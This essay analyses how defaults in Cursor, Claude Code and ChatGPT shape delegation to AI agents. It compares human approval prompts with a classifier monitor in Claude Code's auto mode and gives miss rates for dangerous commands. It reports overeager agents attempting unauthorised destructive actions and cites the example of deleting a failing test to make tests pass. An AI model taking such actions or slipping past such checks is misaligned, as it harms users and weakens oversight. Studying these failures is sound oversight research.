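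In the survey, respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time, and no one described agents as suitable for fully autonomous work. "I am always reading the output and steering," one wrote. Still, 31 of the 99 respondents used several agents.

There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. People tend to work more carefully when they are being watched, and two researchers were on the video call. Only 249 of the 4,141 GitHub users connected with AI projects who received the survey answered it, and the models were a year older than today's. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how reviewers said they intended to review code and what they did.

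Their own, more recent interviews describe the same range of methods. Practitioners set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens or review it afterwards. They choose based on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they have and what an action could damage. They are generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and set stricter limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive commands. For them, any single default will be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others, so a switch to another mode may reflect the day's work more than their general trust in agents.

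These accounts can be checked against developers' behaviour in the SWE-chat logs. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer committed. That was true of 41% of sessions overall, and the share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Huang and colleagues' title may therefore no longer describe the way many developers work, although a developer can let an agent write all the code and still read every line.

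Many users apparently do read at least some of the agent's output. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and this rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all the code or only part of it. They interrupted the agent mid-turn roughly a tenth as often, so most of the supervision recorded in the logs happens after the agent has stopped. A permission mode doesn't directly affect that kind of checking, and a study that counts only approvals and interruptions will miss it.

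Developers may complain often and still not review the agent's work carefully. They kept 65% of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have written better code in the vibe-coding sessions, or developers may have checked it less carefully. An automated security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded work and 0.15 in the shared work. People may choose vibe coding for riskier or less important projects, but the difference still suggests that they checked the agent's code less thoroughly.

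## What happened when products changed their defaults?

Cursor, Claude Code and ChatGPT have each changed a default in a way that could affect how much people delegate. If such a change reaches only some users, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. The results so far suggest that a new default can, within days, change how a product handles people's requests, but they provide much less evidence about whether people then delegate more work.

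| Product and date | Old default | New default | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, February 2025 | Separate tabs for chat, composer and agent | One panel that opens in agent mode | 39% more merged pull requests |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The user approves most actions | A classifier reviews them | Nine times longer between interruptions |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | The user picks the model | A router picks it for each question | Daily use of reasoning models up from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers |

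Only the Claude Code change involved permissions, and its main figure dates from before the new default took effect.

### Cursor puts its agent first

Cursor released its coding agent in November 2024 and made it the default on 19 February 2025. Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025) describes the change as a way to end confusion between three overlapping ways of asking for help. The new default applied to both existing and new users, according to Cursor's forum announcement *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!* Users could still choose Edit mode for precise changes or Ask mode for questions and planning from a menu.

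Cursor's new default sent requests to the agent unless the user chose something else. It did not change approval settings. Running tools without approval had a separate setting, "Yolo mode", and the agent stopped after 25 tool calls until the user pressed "continue".

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied what followed. Schulz (2025), in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, gives Cursor's account of the results. Sarkar used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In its simplest form the calculation is

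effect = (A₁ / A₀) ÷ (B₁ / B₀) − 1

where A₀ and A₁ are weekly merges before and after the change in organisations that had the agent, and B₀ and B₁ are the same figures for organisations that didn't. Suppose the first group went from 100 merges a week to 150 while the second went from 100 to 108. The effect would be 1.5 ÷ 1.08 − 1, or about 39%. Those four numbers are invented, but 39% is the increase Sarkar found.

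Merged pull requests didn't become noticeably smaller, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces. The share of merges that teams later reversed didn't change significantly either, and the share that fixed bugs fell slightly.

Press coverage made the evidence sound broader than it was. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of developers across 1,000 organisations, but the 39% comes from only 32 of those organisations. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* explains that Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't. He used the larger sample for other questions and found, for example, that experienced developers accept more of the agent's code.

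With only eight organisations in the comparison group, one unusual case can change the estimate a lot. In the invented example, suppose the eight were the same size and one merged half as much as it otherwise would have, perhaps because of layoffs. The group's growth would then be about 1% instead of 8%, and the estimated effect would be 48% instead of 39%.

### Did the default cause the increase?

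Even a much larger version of this study wouldn't isolate the effect of the default, because Sarkar compared Cursor customers with non-customers. The 24 organisations were already using Cursor before the agent came out, and the other eight didn't use it at all during the period. A test of the default would compare Cursor customers who had the new default with others who still had the old one. The 39% also includes the effects of everything else Cursor's customers gained in those months, including better models, a simpler interface and an agent that could search the web by itself.

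It also isn't clear how much of the effect of the agent's release the 39% estimate includes. Schulz describes comparing output before and after the agent became the default, while Research-Driven Engineering Leadership describes a natural experiment around the agent's release three months earlier. If the "before" period ended at the release, the estimate includes the benefit of having an agent at all. If it ended in February, when the agent became the default, the estimate leaves out part of that benefit because some developers were already using the agent by choice.

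Neither account of Sarkar's study gives the number of people who started using the agent because it was the default, but Cursor has published figures that give a rough idea of agent use. According to *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026), Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its autocomplete feature, as agent users in March 2025, a few weeks after the change. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users.

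Some people use both features, so these ratios don't give exact shares. If nobody used both in March 2025, agent users made up 29% of the people who used either one. If every agent user also used Tab, they made up 40%. Either way, most people in this group weren't using the agent, although Cursor had made it the default. Cursor released the update gradually, so some may not have had it yet.

This makes it harder to attribute the whole 39% to the default. If 40% of developers used the agent and had previously merged as much as their colleagues, they would have had to nearly double their output to raise the total by 39%, and some were already using the agent before February. The 24 organisations may have used the agent more than other customers, or most of the increase may have come later, as agent use grew.

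Truell attributes that growth mainly to better models. He writes that habits shifted slowly through the summer of 2025, then rapidly with a series of model releases over the winter. The agent was already the default for nearly all of the year in which its use grew more than fifteenfold, so the default can't explain the timing. It may have helped by putting the agent in front of people who would later find it useful.

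A later study by Sarkar, this time with Cursor, also shows large changes without a new default to explain them. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports that developers at 500 companies sent 44% more messages per person between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages that the study classed as highly complex rose by 68%, and simple ones by 22%. Cursor attributes this to better models, but the account describes no comparison group. If use can rise by 44% under the same default, a similar rise after a default changes is weak evidence that the new default caused it.

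### Do more merges mean more finished work?

Merged pull requests are also an imperfect measure of what a team produces. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by about 30%. A merge comes between a commit and a release, so 39% more merges probably means a smaller increase in finished software.

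The steady reversal rate is reassuring, but teams mostly reverse changes that break something they notice. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) used broader measures of quality to compare open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. Development sped up at first, but the gain faded, while code complexity and warnings from automated checks stayed higher. The study measured the effect of adopting Cursor at all, so it doesn't contradict Sarkar's result, but it suggests that a steady reversal rate over six months isn't enough to rule out problems that build up slowly.

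### What has Anthropic measured?

Anthropic published two usage figures in support of auto mode a week before the new default took effect, so neither can show the effect of the change.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of that increase would occur even if users delegated the same work, because removing approval prompts lengthens the time between interruptions. For example, eight evenly spaced prompts divide a 45-minute task into nine stretches of five minutes. Without the prompts, the same task is one 45-minute stretch, which is nine times as long.

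Larger tasks could also explain part of the increase. If people gave the agent tasks that were 50% longer and the number of stretches per task fell from nine to 1.5, the average stretch would still be nine times as long. Users may also have chosen auto mode for work that needs little input. Anthropic would have to publish the length of whole tasks, or the number of actions per instruction, to show how much of the ninefold increase was extra delegation.

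The second figure is from Anthropic's announcement of the new default. At Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, the people who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared them with colleagues who used other modes or with their own earlier output.

If the comparison was between auto mode users and their colleagues, the difference could come entirely from who chose auto mode. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and everyone else ships five, whatever mode they use. If half of auto mode users are heavy users but only a fifth of the others are, auto mode users average 7.5 pull requests and the others average 6, a gap of exactly 25%. Comparing people with their own earlier output would remove this problem, but the difference would then include any benefit from newer models.

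One of Anthropic's customer stories makes the first explanation plausible. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started building his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released it. His version approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now often has three or four sessions running at once. An engineer like him would probably ship more than his colleagues in any mode, and he didn't need a default to find auto mode.

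Zhou's overnight work also shows the difference between making a mode available and making it the default. He started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three pull requests. Bypass mode could presumably have run the same job, but his employer, Nuro, considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether. Nuro would accept auto mode, so the gain came from having that mode available. Garner Health, which did change the default for its staff, similarly credits auto mode with making parts of its research process possible, but doesn't say how much making it the default added.

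For some users, auto mode means more checking than they would otherwise have. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, works in bursts of about twenty minutes. He wanted the speed of bypass mode with less risk, rather than longer runs. If many people like him switch from bypass mode to auto mode, auto mode use rises while the number of unreviewed actions falls.

### How many people switched back?

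Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include a figure for how many people returned to manual mode, and I know of none published since. This is the most obvious gap in the evidence, because without that figure we can't tell whether most people kept the new default or half of them rejected it.

Even if published, a simple count of users who switched back from auto mode might include people who had chosen it for most of their work. Zhou, for example, switches out of auto mode when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and Kunsman does so for work on live infrastructure. It would be more useful to report how many users saved manual mode as their starting mode and, separately, how many sessions changed mode partway through.

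People can also leave a new default for reasons unrelated to how much they want to delegate, so counting departures can overstate opposition to the default. When Cursor made its agent the default, several users complained that they could no longer use even the chat and edit features, because they had turned off a network setting that the new version needed. One went back to an older version and offered to test a new one when it was ready, and another returned to a different editor.

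### ChatGPT starts choosing the model

A change to ChatGPT in August 2025 gives clearer evidence that a default can affect behaviour. Before then, users had to switch between OpenAI's models by hand (9to5Mac, 2025). Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at greater length before answering. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, which selects the kind of model that answers each question.

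Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported how many people used a reasoning model each day. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes his figures on his blog:

| Plan | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

Willison said the figures showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from the standard model. Even among Plus subscribers, who paid for the service, 93% hadn't used a reasoning model on a typical day.

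The new figures don't show what share of people accepted the default. The router sends only some questions to a reasoning model, and someone who asked for a recipe that day may not have needed a reasoning model. The methods for separating default-followers from people with a firm preference therefore don't work here. The 24% also combines people whose questions the router sent to a reasoning model with people who chose one themselves, and Altman didn't say how many were in each group.

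OpenAI could also increase the measured use of reasoning models, even if people asked the same questions, by lowering the router's threshold for treating a question as hard enough. It adjusted that threshold during the first week. Similarly, a more permissive classifier in auto mode would lengthen the time between interruptions even if users delegated the same tasks.

Several other things that week could have raised the figures. Altman's list of updates, which Willison also reproduces, includes higher limits for Plus users and a plan to make it easier to select reasoning by hand. People were also trying out a new model. But the router had broken for part of a day shortly after the launch, which would have lowered the figures.

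OpenAI had also removed alternatives that people relied on, such as GPT-4o, without warning, The Decoder reported. It restored GPT-4o for Plus users only after complaints. The router's first days therefore partly show how people responded to a restriction on their choices. OpenAI later let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, which made the router a default they could override.

Still, I find it hard to explain the jump without the router. The share of free users using reasoning models rose at least sevenfold within days, and OpenAI had designed the router so that people would no longer need to choose a model. Curiosity and a better menu may explain part of the rise among Plus subscribers, but they are less likely to explain most of the rise among free users, hardly any of whom had selected a reasoning model before.

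### When OpenAI removed the router

Four months later, on 11 December 2025, OpenAI reversed the change for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. It stopped switching them to reasoning models automatically and made GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to saving money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on users, who have learned to expect good software to be fast.

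The reversal could have been more informative than the launch. Many free users should have started selecting reasoning by hand once the router was gone if they had come to value it during those four months. If they had never noticed it, the share should have fallen back to about 1%. OpenAI presumably has data on the share after the reversal but doesn't seem to have published it.

Model selection has since worked differently for the two groups of customers. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, users can turn automatic switching on or off from the model menu, which only paid plans have. A more recent page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as both the default model for Free and Go users and the model behind their separate Think option.

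### An experiment on how people give instructions

None of these companies appears to have published a randomised test of its new default. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related psychology experiment that randomly varied how people gave instructions, rather than the default. It paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could earn more by lying.

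Some participants reported the die rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. One group wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a three, and about 75% of them stayed honest. Another group set a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, and only 12% to 16% of them asked for fully honest reports. A third group chose examples for the machine to learn from, and they also cheated more than people who wrote rules. The pattern held when people could choose whether to delegate.

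A likely explanation is that asking for profit feels less like lying than writing "if the die shows three, report six". People who set a goal don't have to spell out the dishonest step, and the machine fills it in.

Approval prompts work a little like the explicit rules, because they show the user each specific action. In auto mode, a user can state a goal and never see the command that achieves it. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to "get the tests passing" and never have to approve the deletion of a failing test. The experiment suggests that not seeing the commands could change what people are willing to request, as well as how long they leave the agent alone.

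The comparison is loose, though. The participants had a financial reason to cheat, while most programmers want their code to work. People in manual mode also state a general goal before they see the specific actions. The experiment varied what people had to spell out before the machine acted, so it doesn't show whether a later prompt would make them reconsider.

### What the bundled changes hide

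The router had a faster visible effect than Cursor's new default, probably because users didn't have to change what they did. They could type the same question as the day before and get an answer from a reasoning model. Cursor's default only determined where a request went, so people who normally wrote code with autocomplete had to change their habits before they delegated anything to the agent.

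Auto mode will probably reduce manual approvals almost at once, just as use of reasoning models rose. But users still have to think of larger tasks and decide to delegate them. If they do so at all, I expect this to happen more gradually, as it did with Cursor's agent, and it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to improvements in the models.

Companies also tend to make a feature the default when they think it has become good enough, and they often release other improvements at about the same time. Before-and-after comparisons of output therefore usually overstate the default's effect. Comparisons of who uses a feature can understate that effect, because the most willing users have often chosen the feature already.

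Anthropic is well placed to separate some of these effects because it introduced its changes in stages. The week between dropping the classifier charge and changing the default could show the effect of the lower price alone. Anthropic could also compare Team organisations with similar Enterprise ones over the roughly six weeks when most Enterprise customers kept the old default, excluding organisations whose administrators had already chosen a starting mode.

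This comparison would work well for measuring approvals and switching back, which should change quickly, but it might miss changes in the kind of work people delegate. In Sarkar's later study, developers first used better models for more of the same work and only began giving them more complex tasks after four to six weeks. By then, Enterprise users were getting the new default too.

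## Do approval prompts limit what is handed over?

Claude Code users approve nearly every action that needs their permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. With so few refusals, prompting by default may take up users' time without changing much of what the agent does. Whether this is true depends on which actions users refuse, and on which tasks they never start because they would have to stay and answer prompts.

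### What does a 97% approval rate show?

Anthropic reads the August figure as a sign that many users click "yes" by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. An approval rate alone can't show how closely people read the prompts. Suppose that five of every 1,000 prompts are for something dangerous and that the user wants all the other actions. A user who read every prompt carefully would approve 99.5% of them. A user who approved everything without reading would have a rate only half a percentage point higher, but would let through all five dangerous actions.

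In that example, real users, who approve 97% of actions, refuse six times as many as the perfect reviewer, so most of their refusals would be unrelated to danger. They may just want the agent to do the job another way.

If users refuse 3% of prompts, they also refuse at least one prompt in more than 3% of tasks. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of refusal, a task with 20 prompts would have a 46% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.97²⁰). Refusals probably cluster in tasks that are going badly, so the true share is likely lower, but users may still refuse something fairly often during long tasks.

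Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code proposes one for approval. This suggests that people do object when they have something worth judging. But one plan covers many actions, and a user who dislikes any part may reject the whole. If a plan had 16 steps and users had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject about 39% of plans with no more scrutiny per step than they give to single commands.

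The agent also writes plans in ordinary language and before it starts work, when changing direction takes little effort. The difference fits the earlier finding that users make most decisions about what to do and leave the agent most decisions about how to do it, which is the kind of decision a command prompt requires.

The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% between March and August is harder to explain. The models improved in those months, and some users switched to auto mode and stopped approving actions themselves. Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated either figure, so they may not cover the same users or the same kinds of prompt.

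### The same 1,000 actions under two defaults

In auto mode, the classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It checks the agent's tool calls against the user's messages, without access to the agent's explanations of what it is doing. A quick first check clears most actions, and a slower one reviews the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and tries to finish the task another way. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

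In March, Anthropic tested this review on 10,000 tool calls that its own employees had made in real work, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. The company also tested it on 52 real cases in which an overeager agent had tried something dangerous that the employee hadn't authorised. The classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

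In some of the 52 cases, the employee had refused the action, so prompts stop real mistakes, at least among people who know the agent unusually well.

At 50 prompts a day, the programmer in the earlier example would get 1,000 in 20 working days. The table applies the August approval rate to those prompts and the March error rate to the same actions in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
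|---|---|---|
| Actions that run | About 970 | About 996 |
| Actions stopped | About 30 | About 4 |
| Who decides | The user | A second model |
| Times the work waits for the user | 1,000 | Normally none |
| User's time, at five seconds a prompt | 83 minutes | Normally none |

The estimate of 996 is probably a little high. The 0.4% comes from a sample of Anthropic employees' tool calls, and the actions that trigger prompts may be riskier than those calls. The estimate is also based on all 1,000 actions being benign. If five were dangerous, the classifier would also block about four of them, and about 992 actions would run.

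At Gusto, one customer, the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. This is roughly in line with the 0.4% block rate, which would produce that result if a typical session had about 26 actions for the classifier to review.

The share of actions that run therefore rises only slightly, from 97% to a little over 99%. The setting mainly changes who decides and how often the work stops. In manual mode, the agent can continue only while someone is there to answer its prompts. If a job needs approval every five minutes and the user starts it at bedtime, the agent works for five minutes and then waits until morning. Nuro's overnight research runs would be impossible in manual mode, even if the engineer would have approved every action.

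An approval rate doesn't measure how much prompts limit delegation, because it leaves out the tasks users never hand over. A user may approve 97% of prompts and still keep a six-hour task for themselves, or split it into pieces small enough to supervise. In that case, prompts limit delegation mainly because the user has to be present to answer them, and only slightly because the user can refuse.

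The 30 refusals still have some value because each one lets the user redirect the agent with a comment. In auto mode, a user who wants a different approach has to notice what the agent is doing and interrupt it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how many dangerous actions people would stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

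The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
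| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, only slightly more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group could also have contained more careless people from the start, because a tester who clicks quickly may reach the 50th prompt sooner than one who reads. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw the dangerous command that late, or whether its timing was random.

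There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% rate applies to ordinary users. Anthropic paid for the study, sells the product that did better in it, and published the result a week before making that product's auto mode the default. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm them, and they probably wanted to finish the task. Being watched may have made them somewhat more careful, but probably not enough to make up for having nothing at stake.

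Earlier research on web browsers gives a rough idea of how much being in a laboratory can affect people's responses to warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, compared their own records of ordinary browsing with two laboratory studies of a very similar Firefox warning. In the laboratory, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through the warning, while in ordinary use people clicked through 33% of the time. In one of the laboratory studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task.

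People heeded the warning 20% to 45% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time at home, which is 1.5 to 3.4 times as often. If Anthropic's experiment understated people's caution by the same factor, real users would stop between 20% and 46% of clearly dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% in the experiment. Even the top of that range is only about half of auto mode's rate.

The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of an unrelated task should be fairly easy to catch for a model that compares each action with the user's request. Real overeager actions are harder to judge because they usually serve the user's goal but go too far. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and 17% of the 52 real cases, so its advantage may be smaller in practice. It is unknown how many of those 52 cases an ordinary user would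 have stopped.

The experiment also measured an average reviewer. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Willison found the argument about fatigue convincing but pointed out that the remaining 11% of dangerous actions would have gone ahead.

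### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses people's own projects, which avoids the main weakness of the experiment. The company took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only users who had agreed to let it train on and analyse their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

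Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the company doesn't say what proportion of all sessions it flagged in each mode. The two invented cases below show why that matters. Each assumes 100,000 sessions in each mode.

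| | Flagged, manual | Flagged, auto | Serious harm, manual (6.3%) | Serious harm, auto (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 24 |
| More flags in auto mode | 500 | 1,500 | 32 | 36 |

In the second case, auto mode causes slightly more serious harm overall, even though a much smaller share of its sessions is flagged. If the safety systems flagged manual sessions more often, the true gap would be wider than the published one.

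The people in the two groups had also chosen their modes, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so a programmer who followed that advice would have used it for the databases and servers where an accident counts as severe. That could explain some of the difference.

It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions a person saw. Many users had saved broad allow rules, which would have let some of these actions run without a prompt. Part of the gap between manual sessions and those checked by a classifier may therefore come from actions that nobody reviewed, rather than from tired reviewers approving them.

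Both comparisons favour auto mode over manual approval as people typically practise it. Neither is independent, and neither is conclusive alone, but they have different weaknesses. The experiment is the stronger evidence because its gap is large enough to remain after a generous correction.

### Why do people stop reading prompts?

Researchers studied inattention to software prompts long before coding agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular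 permissions allowed.

One in five laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect others by mentioning bad permissions in app reviews. That works for an app because thousands of people install the same one. With a coding agent, usually only one person sees a given command in a given project, so a careful user can't warn others.

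Some browser warnings worked much better. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013. People clicked through only 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. The malware warnings were nearly always right, while certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site had been set up badly. The researchers suggested that so many false alarms could teach people to ignore certificate warnings.

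People also decided faster about the warnings they saw most. Among Chrome's certificate warnings, half of the clicks past the most common type came within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired-certificate warnings, which were rarer. People clicked through 82% of the most common type and 57% of the expired-certificate warnings. Salerno and colleagues cite other research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced attention, an effect psychologists call habituation.

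Approval prompts in a coding agent appear more often than any of these warnings, and nearly all of them are for actions the user wants. In the example with five dangerous actions in 1,000, 99.5% of prompts are false alarms. This evidence suggests that people are unlikely to keep reading the prompts closely.

Akhawe and Felt warn against treating every click through a warning as carelessness, since people may go ahead because they correctly judge the risk to be small. When Firefox users opened the dialog for bypassing a certificate warning, about a fifth of the time they unticked a box that would have saved the exception permanently, so they had evidently read at least part of the dialog.

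Making approval take more effort probably wouldn't help much. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet people clicked through Chrome's warnings more often. Better-designed prompts seem more promising. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) reports that improved warnings had since made people more likely to heed them, although many still didn't understand what the warnings meant.

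### How well do people supervise agents?

The most useful independent test suggests that people can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

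Yan compared three designs. One resembles manual mode, another cautious automated review, and the third let participants write rules in advance.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Necessary actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| A model approves some and asks about the rest | 10 | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| The person writes rules for four kinds of action | 10.9 on average | About 40% | High |

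People who approved every action stopped nearly 60% of the unrequested ones, over four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. This study was also a simulation with nothing at stake, so low stakes alone can't explain the low figure in Anthropic's experiment.

Yan's participants had an easier job because they made 18 decisions instead of dozens and read plain descriptions instead of shell commands. They also had a reason to stay alert, since more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse. They approved about 73% of all actions, well below 97%, and their choices depended on the action. When every action needed approval, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it announce their trip in public.

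Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, the model reviewer in this design never blocked anything. It approved eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. So even when a model picks out the right actions for a person to check, the person may still approve them.

A version of this problem arises when Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier has repeatedly blocked actions as risky. The user, who may have been doing something else, then has to decide what to approve. People might read these prompts more carefully because they are rare, but Anthropic's announcement does not include a separate approval rate for them.

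The participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of all the unrequested actions, 56 were of a kind the participant had said beforehand the assistant should never take, but participants still approved 24 of these when prompted.

Yan initially assigned participants to designs at random, but later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group only. The result was similar without those extra people. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, including the one that stopped the fewest unrequested actions, so feeling in control isn't good evidence that prompts are working.

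Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something."

About 77% of them also said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access. If that is true, the approval rate for such actions should be well below 97%, and a breakdown by type of action would be much more informative than the overall figure.

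People may overstate how closely they supervise an agent, because a lapse of attention is hard to notice. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe supervising an agent less closely, but didn't necessarily notice it at the time.

Agents that operate a browser add another difficulty because the person has to follow a moving screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising such agents on websites with manipulative designs. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Supervision still helped participants avoid manipulations they hadn't identified, because they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

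### Prompts that people can't judge

Even an attentive user needs enough information to judge a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. Written plans and previews of file edits give the user far more information, but products rarely offer anything similar for commands.

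A short command can also run a long program that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt carefully may not help a user decide whether to allow it.

The same study examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, and in 80 the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically (a few reports involved both). It concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

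Damage reports can't prove that, because they don show how many people switched off prompts without any accident, or why. But it is a plausible explanation for why a quarter of Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode in June. Gusto also said it adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks altogether. When users bypass checks for this reason, the agent makes nearly all the decisions that the default was meant to leave to them, and no second model checks its actions.

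## Whose interests do defaults serve, and which should be set?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had already written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Their behaviour may have led to the new default. But Anthropic also stood to gain from agents that run for longer, and the weight its choice of default deserves depends partly on how closely its interests match its users'.

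### Did Anthropic follow its users or lead them?

In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as a replacement for bypass mode, mainly for people who had already stopped reviewing actions. Some customers, including Nuro and Gusto, wanted such a replacement.

At the growth rate Anthropic reported, the share of users with such a rule would have risen from 49.5% in June to about 58% in mid-August and 70% in early November, even under the old default. Crediting the new default with all the growth since June would therefore overstate its effect by about 20 points in early November.

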